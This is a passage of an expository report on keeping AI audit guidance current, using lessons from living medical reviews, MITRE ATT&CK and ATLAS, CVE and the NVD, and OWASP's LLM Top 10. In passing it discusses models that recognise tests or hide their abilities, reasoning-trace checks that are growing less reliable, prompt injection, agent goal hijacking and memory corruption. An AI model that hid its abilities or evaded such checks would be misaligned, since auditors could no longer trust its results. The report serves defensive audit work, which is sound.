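Many living reviews are not kept up to date, according to Schünemann's slides, which count only 32 of 76 with more than one update. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023), the published study behind that figure, is less pessimistic, finding that half the updates came no more than 12% later than planned. But of the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, eight had since gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 carried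 a notice that it had been retired. Most of the reviews concerned COVID-19 and the search for them ended in April 2021, so many were at most about a year old and had had little time to be updated.

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 as they stood in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, and only four had been updated more than once. The researchers compared 16 of the reviews with the Australian taskforce's list of trials and found 119 trials that the reviews could have included but had not, about as many as the 118 they had already dealt with.

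The review teams were only partly to blame for this. Forty-nine of the missing trials, nearly all of them, appeared after a team had submitted its review but before Cochrane published it. Cochrane published almost every version submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later came out that quickly. The six authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed also blamed lost funding, the burden of screening and the return to their normal jobs. Some thought their conclusions still held and needed no update, but they had no way of telling readers.

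A missing update can therefore mean either that nothing important has changed or that the team has stopped working on the guidance. The dated "no change" entries described earlier identify the first case, and an expiry date helps with the second. WHO's 2022 version was due to expire after two years unless WHO issued another update, so the advice could not stay in force indefinitely if the work stopped.

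### Screening studies with language models

Language models could take over some of the screening that wore these teams down. The most useful measure of their accuracy is sensitivity, also called recall, the share of relevant studies they find. Sensitivity matters most because a missed study might have triggered a revision, while a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

In one of several tests that Natarajan and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts for successive updates of a review. Depending on the update, it found 58% to 100% of the studies that human screeners had passed at that stage. It found every study that reviewers judged eligible after reading the full text. Human screeners pass many doubtful abstracts that they later reject, and all the model's misses were among these. The simulated reduction in workload was 65% to 85%. The result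 is encouraging, but a single update often adds only a few studies, so a perfect score can rest on a small number of them.

With another tool, LitQuest, people had to screen an average of 36% of the records across seven reviews. A check of a sample of the records it rejected found no mistakes. The tool was estimated to save about seven weeks on a review of 10,000 records.

Extracting data produced more errors. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted data from the same papers, they agreed on 87% of the answers, and 94% of those agreed answers were correct. Where they disagreed, each model criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items to 76%. These figures imply that about 8% of all answers were wrong. More than half of those errors were in answers the models agreed on, so a steward who checked only the disagreements would miss them.

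These figures come from a narrative overview of studies chosen by judgement, and the models are several generations old. Current models may well do better, but a steward should measure that on its own material. For example, it could have people re-screen a random sample of rejected records at every update and publish the number of relevant studies they find.

### Applying the cycle to AI audits

The nearest counterpart in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a research review written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In between, the group issued two shorter Key Updates, one in October 2025 on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The Key Updates show that experts can agree on a summary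 of new AI research between yearly reports. They are less useful as a model for the later steps, because each covers a broad area rather than a single recommendation, and the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. An audit steward could use the report as a source of evidence but would still need its own triggers and panel.

A more serious difficulty is that AI auditing has no register of studies comparable to those for clinical trials, and no agreed outcomes for judging a method. WHO could draw on more than 5,000 registered trials of COVID-19 treatments, which measured outcomes that everyone agreed mattered, such as death and hospital admission. The obvious outcome for an audit method is whether it finds real faults, but few studies measure this. Nobody has a full list of the faults in a working model, so an audit that finds three could have found all of them or only a tenth.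 Researchers can plant faults so that they know what there is to find, though planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

Most audit methods would therefore get a low rating under GRADE. For example, auditors are advised to search a model's reasoning traces for signs that it has recognised a test. Transluce's experiment, described earlier, is good evidence that this check is becoming less reliable, but only indirect evidence of how often it misses a model that is hiding its abilities, which is what an auditor needs to know. Results from older models are also indirect, for much the same reason that antibody trials became less relevant when new variants spread.

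A steward can still give advice when the rating is low, since auditors have to use some method in the meantime, but should make the advice conditional and say which experiment would improve it. The steward could also require less evidence to withdraw a method than to recommend one, as WHO did with the antibodies. One well-run experiment in which the trace check missed most planted faults in a current model would be enough to suspend the advice. To recommend a replacement, the panel could require detection results, including the number of false alarms, on several models from different developers.

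## Maintaining a catalogue of attack techniques

Before choosing a test, an auditor has to decide which attacks to look for. Network defenders have had a shared public list since 2015, called ATT&CK, which MITRE maintains for corporate networks, phones and industrial control systems. Its editors have had to add to it, reorganise it and withdraw parts of it while companies were building their defences around it.

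MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Attacks in which AI is only the attacker's tool belong in ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide by the security software company D3 Security, gives the example of a spying campaign in which a group used Anthropic's Claude Code to do most of the work.

### What the catalogues record

In both catalogues, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Sub-techniques are narrower variants of a technique. A mitigation is a type of defence that can stop a technique from working. ATT&CK also has entries for hacking groups, their software and their campaigns. These include examples of "procedures", the exact ways attackers have carried out a technique. ATLAS has case studies, each describing one attack.

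MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for its own exercises, in which one team imitated known attackers on part of MITRE's network and another tried to detect them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues write in their design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018, revised 2020), that they chose a middle level of detail because broad models of an attack's stages are too vague to connect to a defence, and a database of individual software flaws doesn't show why an attacker would use one. (Vulnerability lists such as CVE and testing manuals such as OWASP's cover the more specific details.) The first public version had 96 techniques under nine tactics. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for corporate networks alone had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics.

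### How a technique gets an entry

Anyone can propose a technique. MITRE's *Contribute* requires the proposer to describe it, provide evidence that real attackers have used it, and explain how it differs from the closest existing entries. MITRE receives too many proposals to answer them all and uses many of them to improve existing entries.

The editors can add a technique, add a sub-technique or expand an existing entry. Strom and colleagues give two examples. Process injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, got its own entry because many groups use it and it differs enough from related methods. SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a badly secured website, went into a broader entry on attacking public-facing applications. It is very common, but defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way. The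 editors therefore consider both how often attackers use a technique and whether a separate entry would help defenders.

Each new entry gets a permanent identifier, such as T1685, and a version number starting at 1.0. A change to a technique's name or scope raises the number to 2.0, and a smaller change, such as a new example, raises it to 1.1. MITRE corrects typing errors without changing the number. It publishes all these changes at the next release and credits outside contributors by name.

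MITRE's evidence rule has become stricter. In 2020, Strom and colleagues allowed the editors to include some published techniques known only from red teams (defenders who act as attackers), reasoning that real attackers often copy such work. MITRE's current rules for contributors exclude techniques seen only in a laboratory or a red-team exercise.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, still lists public research on new techniques as a source. The page is probably out of date, since it also describes ATT&CK as having two parts, and MITRE added a third, for industrial control systems, in 2020. A steward has to maintain its own rules as well as the catalogue, because a contributor who read only this page could spend weeks preparing a proposal that MITRE would reject.

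### Grading the evidence for each technique

ATLAS has a different evidence rule. In September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), MITRE added a "technique maturity" field with three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
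- **Realized:** an attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

The maturity field lets MITRE add a technique as "feasible" soon after researchers show that it works, and change that one field if an attacker later uses it. Defenders can therefore read about a technique before it has claimed a victim, and can still distinguish it from techniques that attackers are known to have used. The identifier stays the same when the field changes, so existing references to the technique still work.

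These levels are much cruder than the GRADE ratings that medical panels use. They record where a technique has worked, not how often it works or how much damage it does. A technique that defeats almost every model in the laboratory can rank below a crude one that succeeded once against a poorly defended company. The levels also need updating, because an entry understates the evidence if nobody raises its level after a real attack.

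Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by maturity. An auditor with little time could reasonably start with the "realized" techniques. Leaving out the rest would be a mistake, because victims often keep attacks secret, so some "demonstrated" techniques may already be in use.

### How often to publish

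ATLAS grew quickly in its first four years. The figures for June 2021 come from MITRE (2021), and those for September 2025 come from the release that introduced the maturity field.

| ATLAS contents | June 2021 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 |

The number of tactics hardly changed, which fits the view of Strom and colleagues that attackers' goals are fairly stable while their methods multiply. But the growth in techniques doesn't measure the growth of the threat, because it depends partly on how finely the editors divide techniques and on who offers to help. The September 2025 release alone added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, mostly about AI agents, and MITRE developed them with one company, Zenity.

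The catalogue kept growing after that. Cunningham and Dotter report that a joint project between MITRE and 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project began in 2024 and finished this phase with the April 2026 updates. Some of these additions may already be in the September figures, so adding the two sets of numbers together could count some of them twice.

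MITRE publishes a major version of ATT&CK every April and October, with small updates in between. ATLAS used to have no fixed release schedule. MITRE listed 18 updates to it from June 2021 to October 2025, one to seven months apart. By May 2026 MITRE had moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

Faster releases reach defenders sooner but give everyone who uses the catalogue more work. Many organisations keep mappings, which are tables linking each technique to the defences against it. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) sets out the year's plans for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works with companies. In February 2026 the centre was still planning to update its existing mappings to the October 2025 version of ATT&CK, and the next version came out in April. The centre wants to use AI to speed up this work.

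If MITRE's own research centre has trouble with two versions a year, most audit firms would struggle with twelve. However, the work depends on what each release changes. Adding an entry leaves existing mappings intact, but moving or renaming one can break them. The steward of an audit catalogue could therefore add entries every month and change existing ones only on one or two dates a year, announced well ahead.

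Some attacks need attention in less than a month. In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and charted the order of the steps. The team then looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. Defenders can start with those, because blocking one may stop several attacks.

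MITRE now has a format for such work, the ATLAS Rapid Response Report. These reports serve as interim guidance, because defenders can act on them before the editors settle the wording and place of any new entry. They also use the catalogue's existing terms, so their findings are easy to transfer to it later. Cunningham and Dotter describe the process as faster but don't give a time from incident to report, so it's hard to say how much faster.

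### Splitting a tactic that companies already used

The most disruptive recent change to ATT&CK concerned the Defense Evasion tactic (TA0005). MITRE defined it as the techniques attackers use to avoid detection, which ranged from disguising malicious files to switching off security software. D3 Security explains that this combination was awkward because an analyst dealing with hidden attackers still has working tools and has to find the malicious activity among normal events, whereas a defender whose tools have been switched off has to notice that expected signals have stopped and contain the damage at once.

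Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics. Stealth covers hiding, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or damaging defences. Some techniques belong to both, and a few moved to other tactics altogether. Most techniques kept their identifiers, but some important ones changed:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) | Same identifier, new name and narrower meaning |
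| No separate tactic | Defense Impairment (TA0112) | New identifier |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Three entries merged into one new one |
| Other sub-techniques of T1562 | Entries under Defense Impairment | Each has a new identifier |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) or Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | Someone has to choose for each case |

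The change to TA0005 is the easiest to miss. A company's search for that identifier still runs without error after the update, but it now finds fewer techniques. A search for T1562 fails, which someone may notice. MITRE probably kept TA0005 to spare users work, but for an auditor, an identifier without a version number is ambiguous. The numbering rules in the 2020 design paper don't solve this, because they cover techniques, groups, software and mitigations but not tactics.

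MITRE gave more than six months' warning before the release. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that MITRE presented the plan at its conference, which MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025) dates to 14–15 October 2025. MITRE explained its reasons in a post in March and published transition guidance with the new version. The name of the second tactic changed after the conference, where it was called Impair Defenses, so a company that relabelled its rules early would have had to do it again.

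MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the April release also links to two changelogs, one for people and one in machine-readable JSON. MITRE lists the old and new value of each changed field. A separate "crosswalk", available in JSON and as a spreadsheet, shows where each technique from Defense Evasion went. Software can use these files to replace identifiers automatically, except for T1211, where a person has to determine whether each detection rule detects attackers who are hiding or attackers who are damaging the defences.

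D3 Security advises starting from the crosswalk, checking every use of TA0005, reassigning the rules for T1562 and testing the rules along the way, since a rule that didn't work before won't work under a new label. D3 sells software that does some of this, but the advice makes sense without it. Companies may not be able to postpone the change. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, users of its security product who create or edit a custom rule can now choose only version 19 labels. An auditor who needs the old labels should ask for a copy before the company updates.

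ATT&CK has been reorganised on this scale before. In Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*, the head of ATT&CK said that the previous version, in October 2025, would make the biggest changes to the framework's defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things".

### An entry that came back

MITRE "revokes" an entry when it replaces it with another and "deprecates" an entry when it retires it without a replacement. In the April release, MITRE revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems and named the successor of each. "Default Credentials", for example, became a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials". A deprecated entry disappears from the website's menus and main table but stays in the downloadable data.

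This proved useful in October 2026, when version 20 restored "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", a technique for attacking phones that had last appeared in version 11. A year earlier, Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates across enterprise, mobile, and ICS* reported the return of another phone technique, which MITRE had deprecated in version 7.

Because MITRE had kept the records, it could restore an old entry under its old name instead of creating a new one for the same behaviour. An auditor who left a technique out of a test plan because MITRE had deprecated it should reconsider that decision if MITRE restores the technique.

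### Stating what an audit covered

Auditors and security teams often summarise their work as "coverage", the share of a catalogue's techniques that they tested or can detect. That share can change when the catalogue changes, even if their testing and detection stay the same.

Suppose that in January 2026 an auditor tests a developer's defences against 40 Defense Evasion techniques, and the developer detects 30 of them, or 75%. Under version 19, 24 of the 40 count as Stealth and 16 as Defense Impairment. If the developer had detected 22 of the Stealth techniques and eight of the others, its scores would be 92% and 50%. A reader who looked up TA0005 in both years would see a rise from 75% to 92% and might conclude that the defences had improved. In fact nothing had changed except the label, and the more important result, that attackers could disable the developer's defences half the time without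 anyone noticing, would be under a different identifier. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that no technique belongs to both tactics.)

Adding techniques to the catalogue lowers the coverage of earlier audits. An auditor who had tested every ATLAS technique and sub-technique that existed before the September 2025 release would have covered 97 of the 112 in the new version, or 87%. The audit report should describe the 15 new ones as untested rather than failed.

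The percentage can be misleading even when the catalogue stays the same. Strom and colleagues write that covering every technique is unrealistic and that ATT&CK is not a checklist. In their example, an attacker looks up a computer's network settings. A defender who records every use of the usual Windows command might count the technique as covered, but the attacker can get the same information with a different built-in tool.

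MITRE's own research supports this warning. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of 144 detection rules in which the ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the detection was. In a second case study, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, a high share of techniques counted as covered even though there were gaps in coverage of the ways to carry them out. Sundar's plan for 2026 still lists what it means to "cover" a technique as a research question.

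A useful coverage statement therefore gives the version of the catalogue, the techniques tested and the procedures used for each. For example, an auditor could write, "We tested 40 techniques from ATT&CK version 18. Annex A lists them with the procedures we used. We did not test other ways of carrying them out, or techniques that MITRE added later." This is longer than a percentage, but another auditor could repeat the tests and a reader could map the results to a newer version of the catalogue.

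### What the catalogues leave out

Both catalogues favour attacks that someone has noticed and reported. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that most of the incidents defenders discover never become public, and that MITRE has much less information about attacks on Mac and Linux computers than on Windows. A short list of techniques for one kind of system may only mean that few people are looking for them. In 2020 MITRE addressed this by accepting some non-public and circumstantial evidence of use, at the editors' discretion. ATLAS goes further by allowing a technique to have an entry, at a lower maturity level, before anyone has reported an attack. Neither approach helps with attacks that nobody has thought of or detected.

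ATLAS also has a narrower scope than an AI audit. Some threats that METR examines, such as rogue replication, need no attacker, so an auditor who based a test plan only on ATLAS would miss them.

An entry describes what an attacker does and suggests how to detect or prevent it, but it doesn't specify how to test for the technique, including how many attempts to make, what tools to use or which result counts as a failure. One auditor could try five simple prompts and another could spend a month testing, and both could report that they had tested a model for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

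MITRE has started to fill this gap. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and code for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks. Auditors using the code would still have to set their own thresholds.

The influence of companies that sell security products is harder to judge. Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the September 2025 techniques for AI agents, sells security software for AI agents. The 16 companies in the joint project include the security firms CrowdStrike and Fortinet. These companies see many attacks, so a catalogue without their help would be much worse. But they benefit when a catalogue has many detailed entries on the threats their products address, because they can advertise how many they cover. Any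 distortion would probably be in how much detail each threat gets. An area with an active vendor may get 15 entries, while an equally serious threat without one gets a single entry or none. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in ATLAS.

MITRE has several safeguards. Its editors decide what goes in. For ATT&CK they prefer public references, which readers can check, and they recommend types of defence without naming products. MITRE doesn't endorse products that use the catalogue, and it names its contributors, so anyone can see that Zenity helped with the agent techniques. The joint project also includes five banks and a hospital company, which buy security products and have less reason to exaggerate a threat. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an independent council to support the long-term integrity of ATT&CK, which is also relevant to whether MITRE could be a steward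 for audit guidance. The council is advisory, and the announcement concerns ATT&CK, not ATLAS.

These measures work better against false or promotional entries than against gaps, because a missing entry has no contributor to name. The steward of an audit catalogue could also ask contributors to declare any product connected with their proposal, and seek a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell such a product. To make the contents depend less on which companies volunteer, the steward could publish a list of areas with few entries and pay researchers to look for techniques in them.

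## Maintaining vulnerability lists and security testing manuals

ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers do. To protect a particular system, a defender must also know which flaws it contains and how to look for more. Security specialists record this in several kinds of document, which change at very different speeds.

### One flaw in four documents

In May 2023 a criminal group broke into MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies and government agencies use to exchange files. The group used SQL injection, the attack on website databases described earlier. The flaw they exploited appears in four public documents, each with a different purpose.

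| Document | What it contains | How the MOVEit flaw appears |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Individual flaws in named products | CVE-2023-34362, with the affected versions |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | Types of flaw | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | A ranking of common risks | Part of "Injection", third in 2021 and fifth in 2025 |
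| OWASP Web Security Testing Guide | Test procedures | WSTG-INPV-05, testing for SQL injection |

MITRE runs CVE and CWE. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write the other two.

A company can use the CVE record to find out whether its copy of MOVEit is affected and which version to install instead. The CWE entry applies to any program with the same kind of mistake, so it stays useful after every copy of MOVEit has been repaired. The Top 10 helps a manager decide which risks to prioritize, and its rankings change between editions even though SQL injection has hardly changed. Only the testing guide gives an auditor tests to run, such as typing a single quotation mark into a form and checking whether the website returns a database error.

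OWASP's guide also warns that its test identifiers can change between versions. It recommends adding the version to each reference, as in WSTG-v42-INPV-05, because readers will assume that a reference without one means the latest text.

### Numbering flaws in one place and analysing them in another

CVE has grown because MITRE authorises other organisations, mostly software companies, to assign identifiers within an agreed scope, such as their own products. Hundreds of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) now exist. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the product. If that company is a CNA, it reserves an identifier, prepares a fix and then publishes a short record. A "CNA of last resort" handles products that no other CNA covers.

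This arrangement lets thousands of records appear each month without one office checking them all. But their quality varies, and companies have an interest in understating their own flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST has run since 2005, was meant to even out the differences. It copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record with a severity score, the CWE type, references, and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security tools compare that list with a company's inventory, so a record without the list may never set off an alert.

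The severity score is less objective than it looks. Analysts calculate it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System by answering a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three specialists scored 69 flaws, with two working independently on each. The two gave identical answers for only eight flaws, or 12%. The test was strict, since a difference on one question counted as a disagreement even if the final scores were close. NIST replied that its own analysts have months of training and that it double-checks every score. Still, the result suggests that a steward should not spend most of its time calculating a precise score.

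### How the backlog grew

In February 2024 NIST's contract for the analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor, because a larger company had bought the old one, which made it ineligible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had also stopped contributing to the NVD's budget, after paying nearly $3.8 million, about half the total, in the 2023 financial year. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

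NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog stood at about 13,000 flaws at the start of June, and the Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 a month to keep the promise. NIST could have processed about 5,300 a month, even with every analyst trained and working only on enrichment. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

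This happened even though the analysts were working faster. NIST enriched the records of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its database. It now selects flaws by their likely impact and prioritises those in critical software and those that attackers are known to be using. The rest still appear in the database, labelled as lowest priority and not scheduled for immediate enrichment, and users can email NIST to ask for an analysis. NIST also moved the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Much of the old backlog was therefore relabelled without being analysed, so fewer flaws "awaiting analysis" would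 not mean that NIST had caught up.

The number of new flaws has kept rising. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVE records by 18 September, partly because AI models have become good at finding flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the total above 100,000 by 18 November. If both counts are right, about 33,000 records arrived in two months, roughly twice the earlier monthly rate. At its 2025 pace, NIST would analyse well under half of the year's flaws.

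*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked in August for public advice on modernising the database. More automation may help, but the Office of Inspector General also found unnecessary work. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations submitting flaws supplied their own severity scores, yet NIST kept calculating a second one. CISA had started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, sometimes through the same contractor. NIST says the law requires it to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The inspectors accept this but say the law doesn't require NIST to calculate a score for each flaw. NIST has now agreed to stop routinely rescoring flaws that already have a score.

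The duplication arose partly because, until March 2025, the NVD could not show who had supplied each piece of data. NIST declined to import CISA's work because readers would have taken it for NIST's own. NIST's analysts also had to fill in every field of a record before they could publish any of it. A steward could avoid both problems by recording a source for each field and publishing incomplete records.

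### What an audit steward can copy

The CVE system kept working after enrichment stopped in 2024 because identifying a flaw did not depend on analysing it. Companies could still give a new flaw a number, so everyone discussing it could be sure they meant the same one. The steward of an audit manual could also separate identification from analysis when someone reports a fault in a test, for example that the correct answers have leaked onto the internet. It could publish a numbered notice within a day, so that auditors know to be careful with the test while a panel takes weeks to decide how much the leak matters.

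The notice should say that nobody has analysed the report yet. Before the change in April 2026, a missing severity score in the NVD could mean either that an analyst would soon add one or that nobody would ever analyse the report. From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's public dashboard also showed inaccurate figures for two of its status categories. The inspectors surveyed the signatories of an open letter criticising NIST, and 75% of those who replied said they now relied on the NVD less. They had already complained, so the figure probably overstates the loss of trust among ordinary users. But 80% of the same group agreed that the NVD offers data they can't get elsewhere, which suggests that they would have preferred a late analysis, clearly labelled as pending, to none.

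NIST used to re-analyse every vulnerability record that changed after enrichment. It now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. Records whose text has changed can carry a new status, "Modified After Enrichment", which means the analysis may refer to an older description. Audit guidance needs a similar label for tests whose tasks have changed since anyone last checked their thresholds.

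Setting priorities for analysis works only if the priority items have a deadline. NIST gave priority to flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which federal agencies must repair within two weeks, but it set no deadline for its own analysts. The Office of Inspector General judged one weekday a reasonable limit and found that NIST had exceeded it for 34% of the 226 flaws checked. An audit steward could set a limit of, say, three working days for faults that might reverse a published finding, and report how often it meets that limit.

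### The day CVE nearly stopped

A year after the 2024 lapse interrupted the analysis of vulnerabilities, identification itself was at risk. On 15 April 2025, news spread that MITRE's contract to run CVE would expire the next day. Yosry Barsoum, the MITRE vice-president responsible, had warned in a letter of damage to national databases, security products, emergency response and critical infrastructure. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new ones after 16 April.

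CISA, which pays for the CVE programme, extended its contract with MITRE at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* cites federal documents that put the contract at $57.8 million, with an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA used that option, which gave the programme another 11 months, but did not answer questions about what would follow.

The two organisations described the cause differently. CISA later stated that there had been no shortage of money, only a contract administration problem that it had solved before the contract lapsed. Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that someone did have to find money. Public documents don't settle the question. Either way, users worldwide learned with about a day's notice that a system they depended on would stop unless a contract extension was signed.

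Some of them started building alternatives. Members of CVE's board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025), was intended to keep the programme stable and independent. In Luxembourg, the national computer emergency centre CIRCL launched GCVE, which lets participating organisations issue identifiers without getting them from a central body. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, which it had already been planning under a 2022 law before the scare.

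These alternatives reduce the dependence on one US contract, but if three systems each number the same flaw, defenders need a table to match the numbers and may count the flaw three times when an entry is missing. The European database deals with this by listing the CVE number alongside its own. The safest alternative to a shared numbering system is probably one that can take over its numbers rather than compete with it.

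MITRE still operates CVE, and CISA still sponsors it. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that the two renegotiated the contract and removed its March 2026 expiry. The programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget, but this claim rests on Brumfield's unnamed sources. The CVE board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a copy of the article on longform.social (2026). In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence package.

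CISA has since shifted its attention from the programme's survival to its quality. In September 2026 it published a framework with measures such as how quickly the programme makes decisions, how many conflicts of interest it resolves and how reliably its systems run. SC Media's summary also lists users' trust in the programme, which CISA could measure by surveying its partners.

### Ranking the risks of language models

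OWASP has published a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) since 2023. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition removed model theft and added the leaking of system prompts (a developer's hidden instructions to a model) and weaknesses in the databases that models retrieve text from. The latest edition, dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), kept the same ten categories but renamed one and reordered eight.

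| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency: a model has more tools or permissions than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption: attackers run up huge computing costs | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
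| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes on the risks. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents. According to ReversingLabs, these came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and software sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security company Invicti, reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

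The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to security teams defending against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database.

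That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because there would be few incidents whether defenders had contained the risk or overestimated it. The databases may also record prompt injection poorly, since many cases never receive a CVE number. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers try prompt injection and how often they succeed, but companies rarely publish those figures.

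The final order also seems to depend on more than a weighted average of ranks. Such an average would have given prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, a score of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it placed second on both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or its editors must have adjusted the result. Either could be reasonable, but readers need the full calculation before they treat the order as a measurement.

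The evidence for the rise of excessive agency is better, because both the vote and the incidents support it. Having both matters because, as with ATLAS, some of the companies behind the project sell products for controlling AI agents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also works for a security company. In OWASP (2026), the project's September announcement, he describes the incidents as a test of the community's expertise. Checking the vote against them is an improvement, even though they count for only one-quarter of the weight.

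### Why ten risks don't make a test plan

Because the list always has ten places, adding a risk means removing or merging another. Model theft lost its own entry in 2025, although companies still had models worth stealing. The 2026 edition mentions the copying of models under unbounded consumption, where an auditor who read only the headings would miss it. Ranks can also mislead. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in a year, while OWASP widened its scope to include, for example, chat programs that automatically load an image from an address the model has written, which can send private data to an attacker. An auditor who ran out of time and skipped the tenth item would therefore miss a broader subject than the same item covered when it ranked fifth.

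The list also omits many of the risks that arise when a model acts by itself. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers risks such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal or corrupting its memory. Invicti reports that the first list covers models as components of an application, that the second covers models as actors with tools and memory, and that OWASP considers neither complete. Both lists apply to a customer-service model that can issue refunds, because it is both a component and an actor.

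OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which reached version 1 in November 2025, gives auditors test procedures grouped under applications, models, infrastructure and data. Its test for prompt injection, for example, provides sample inputs and describes responses that would indicate a weakness. Auditors still have to set their own thresholds, as they do with MITRE's code for imitating attacks.

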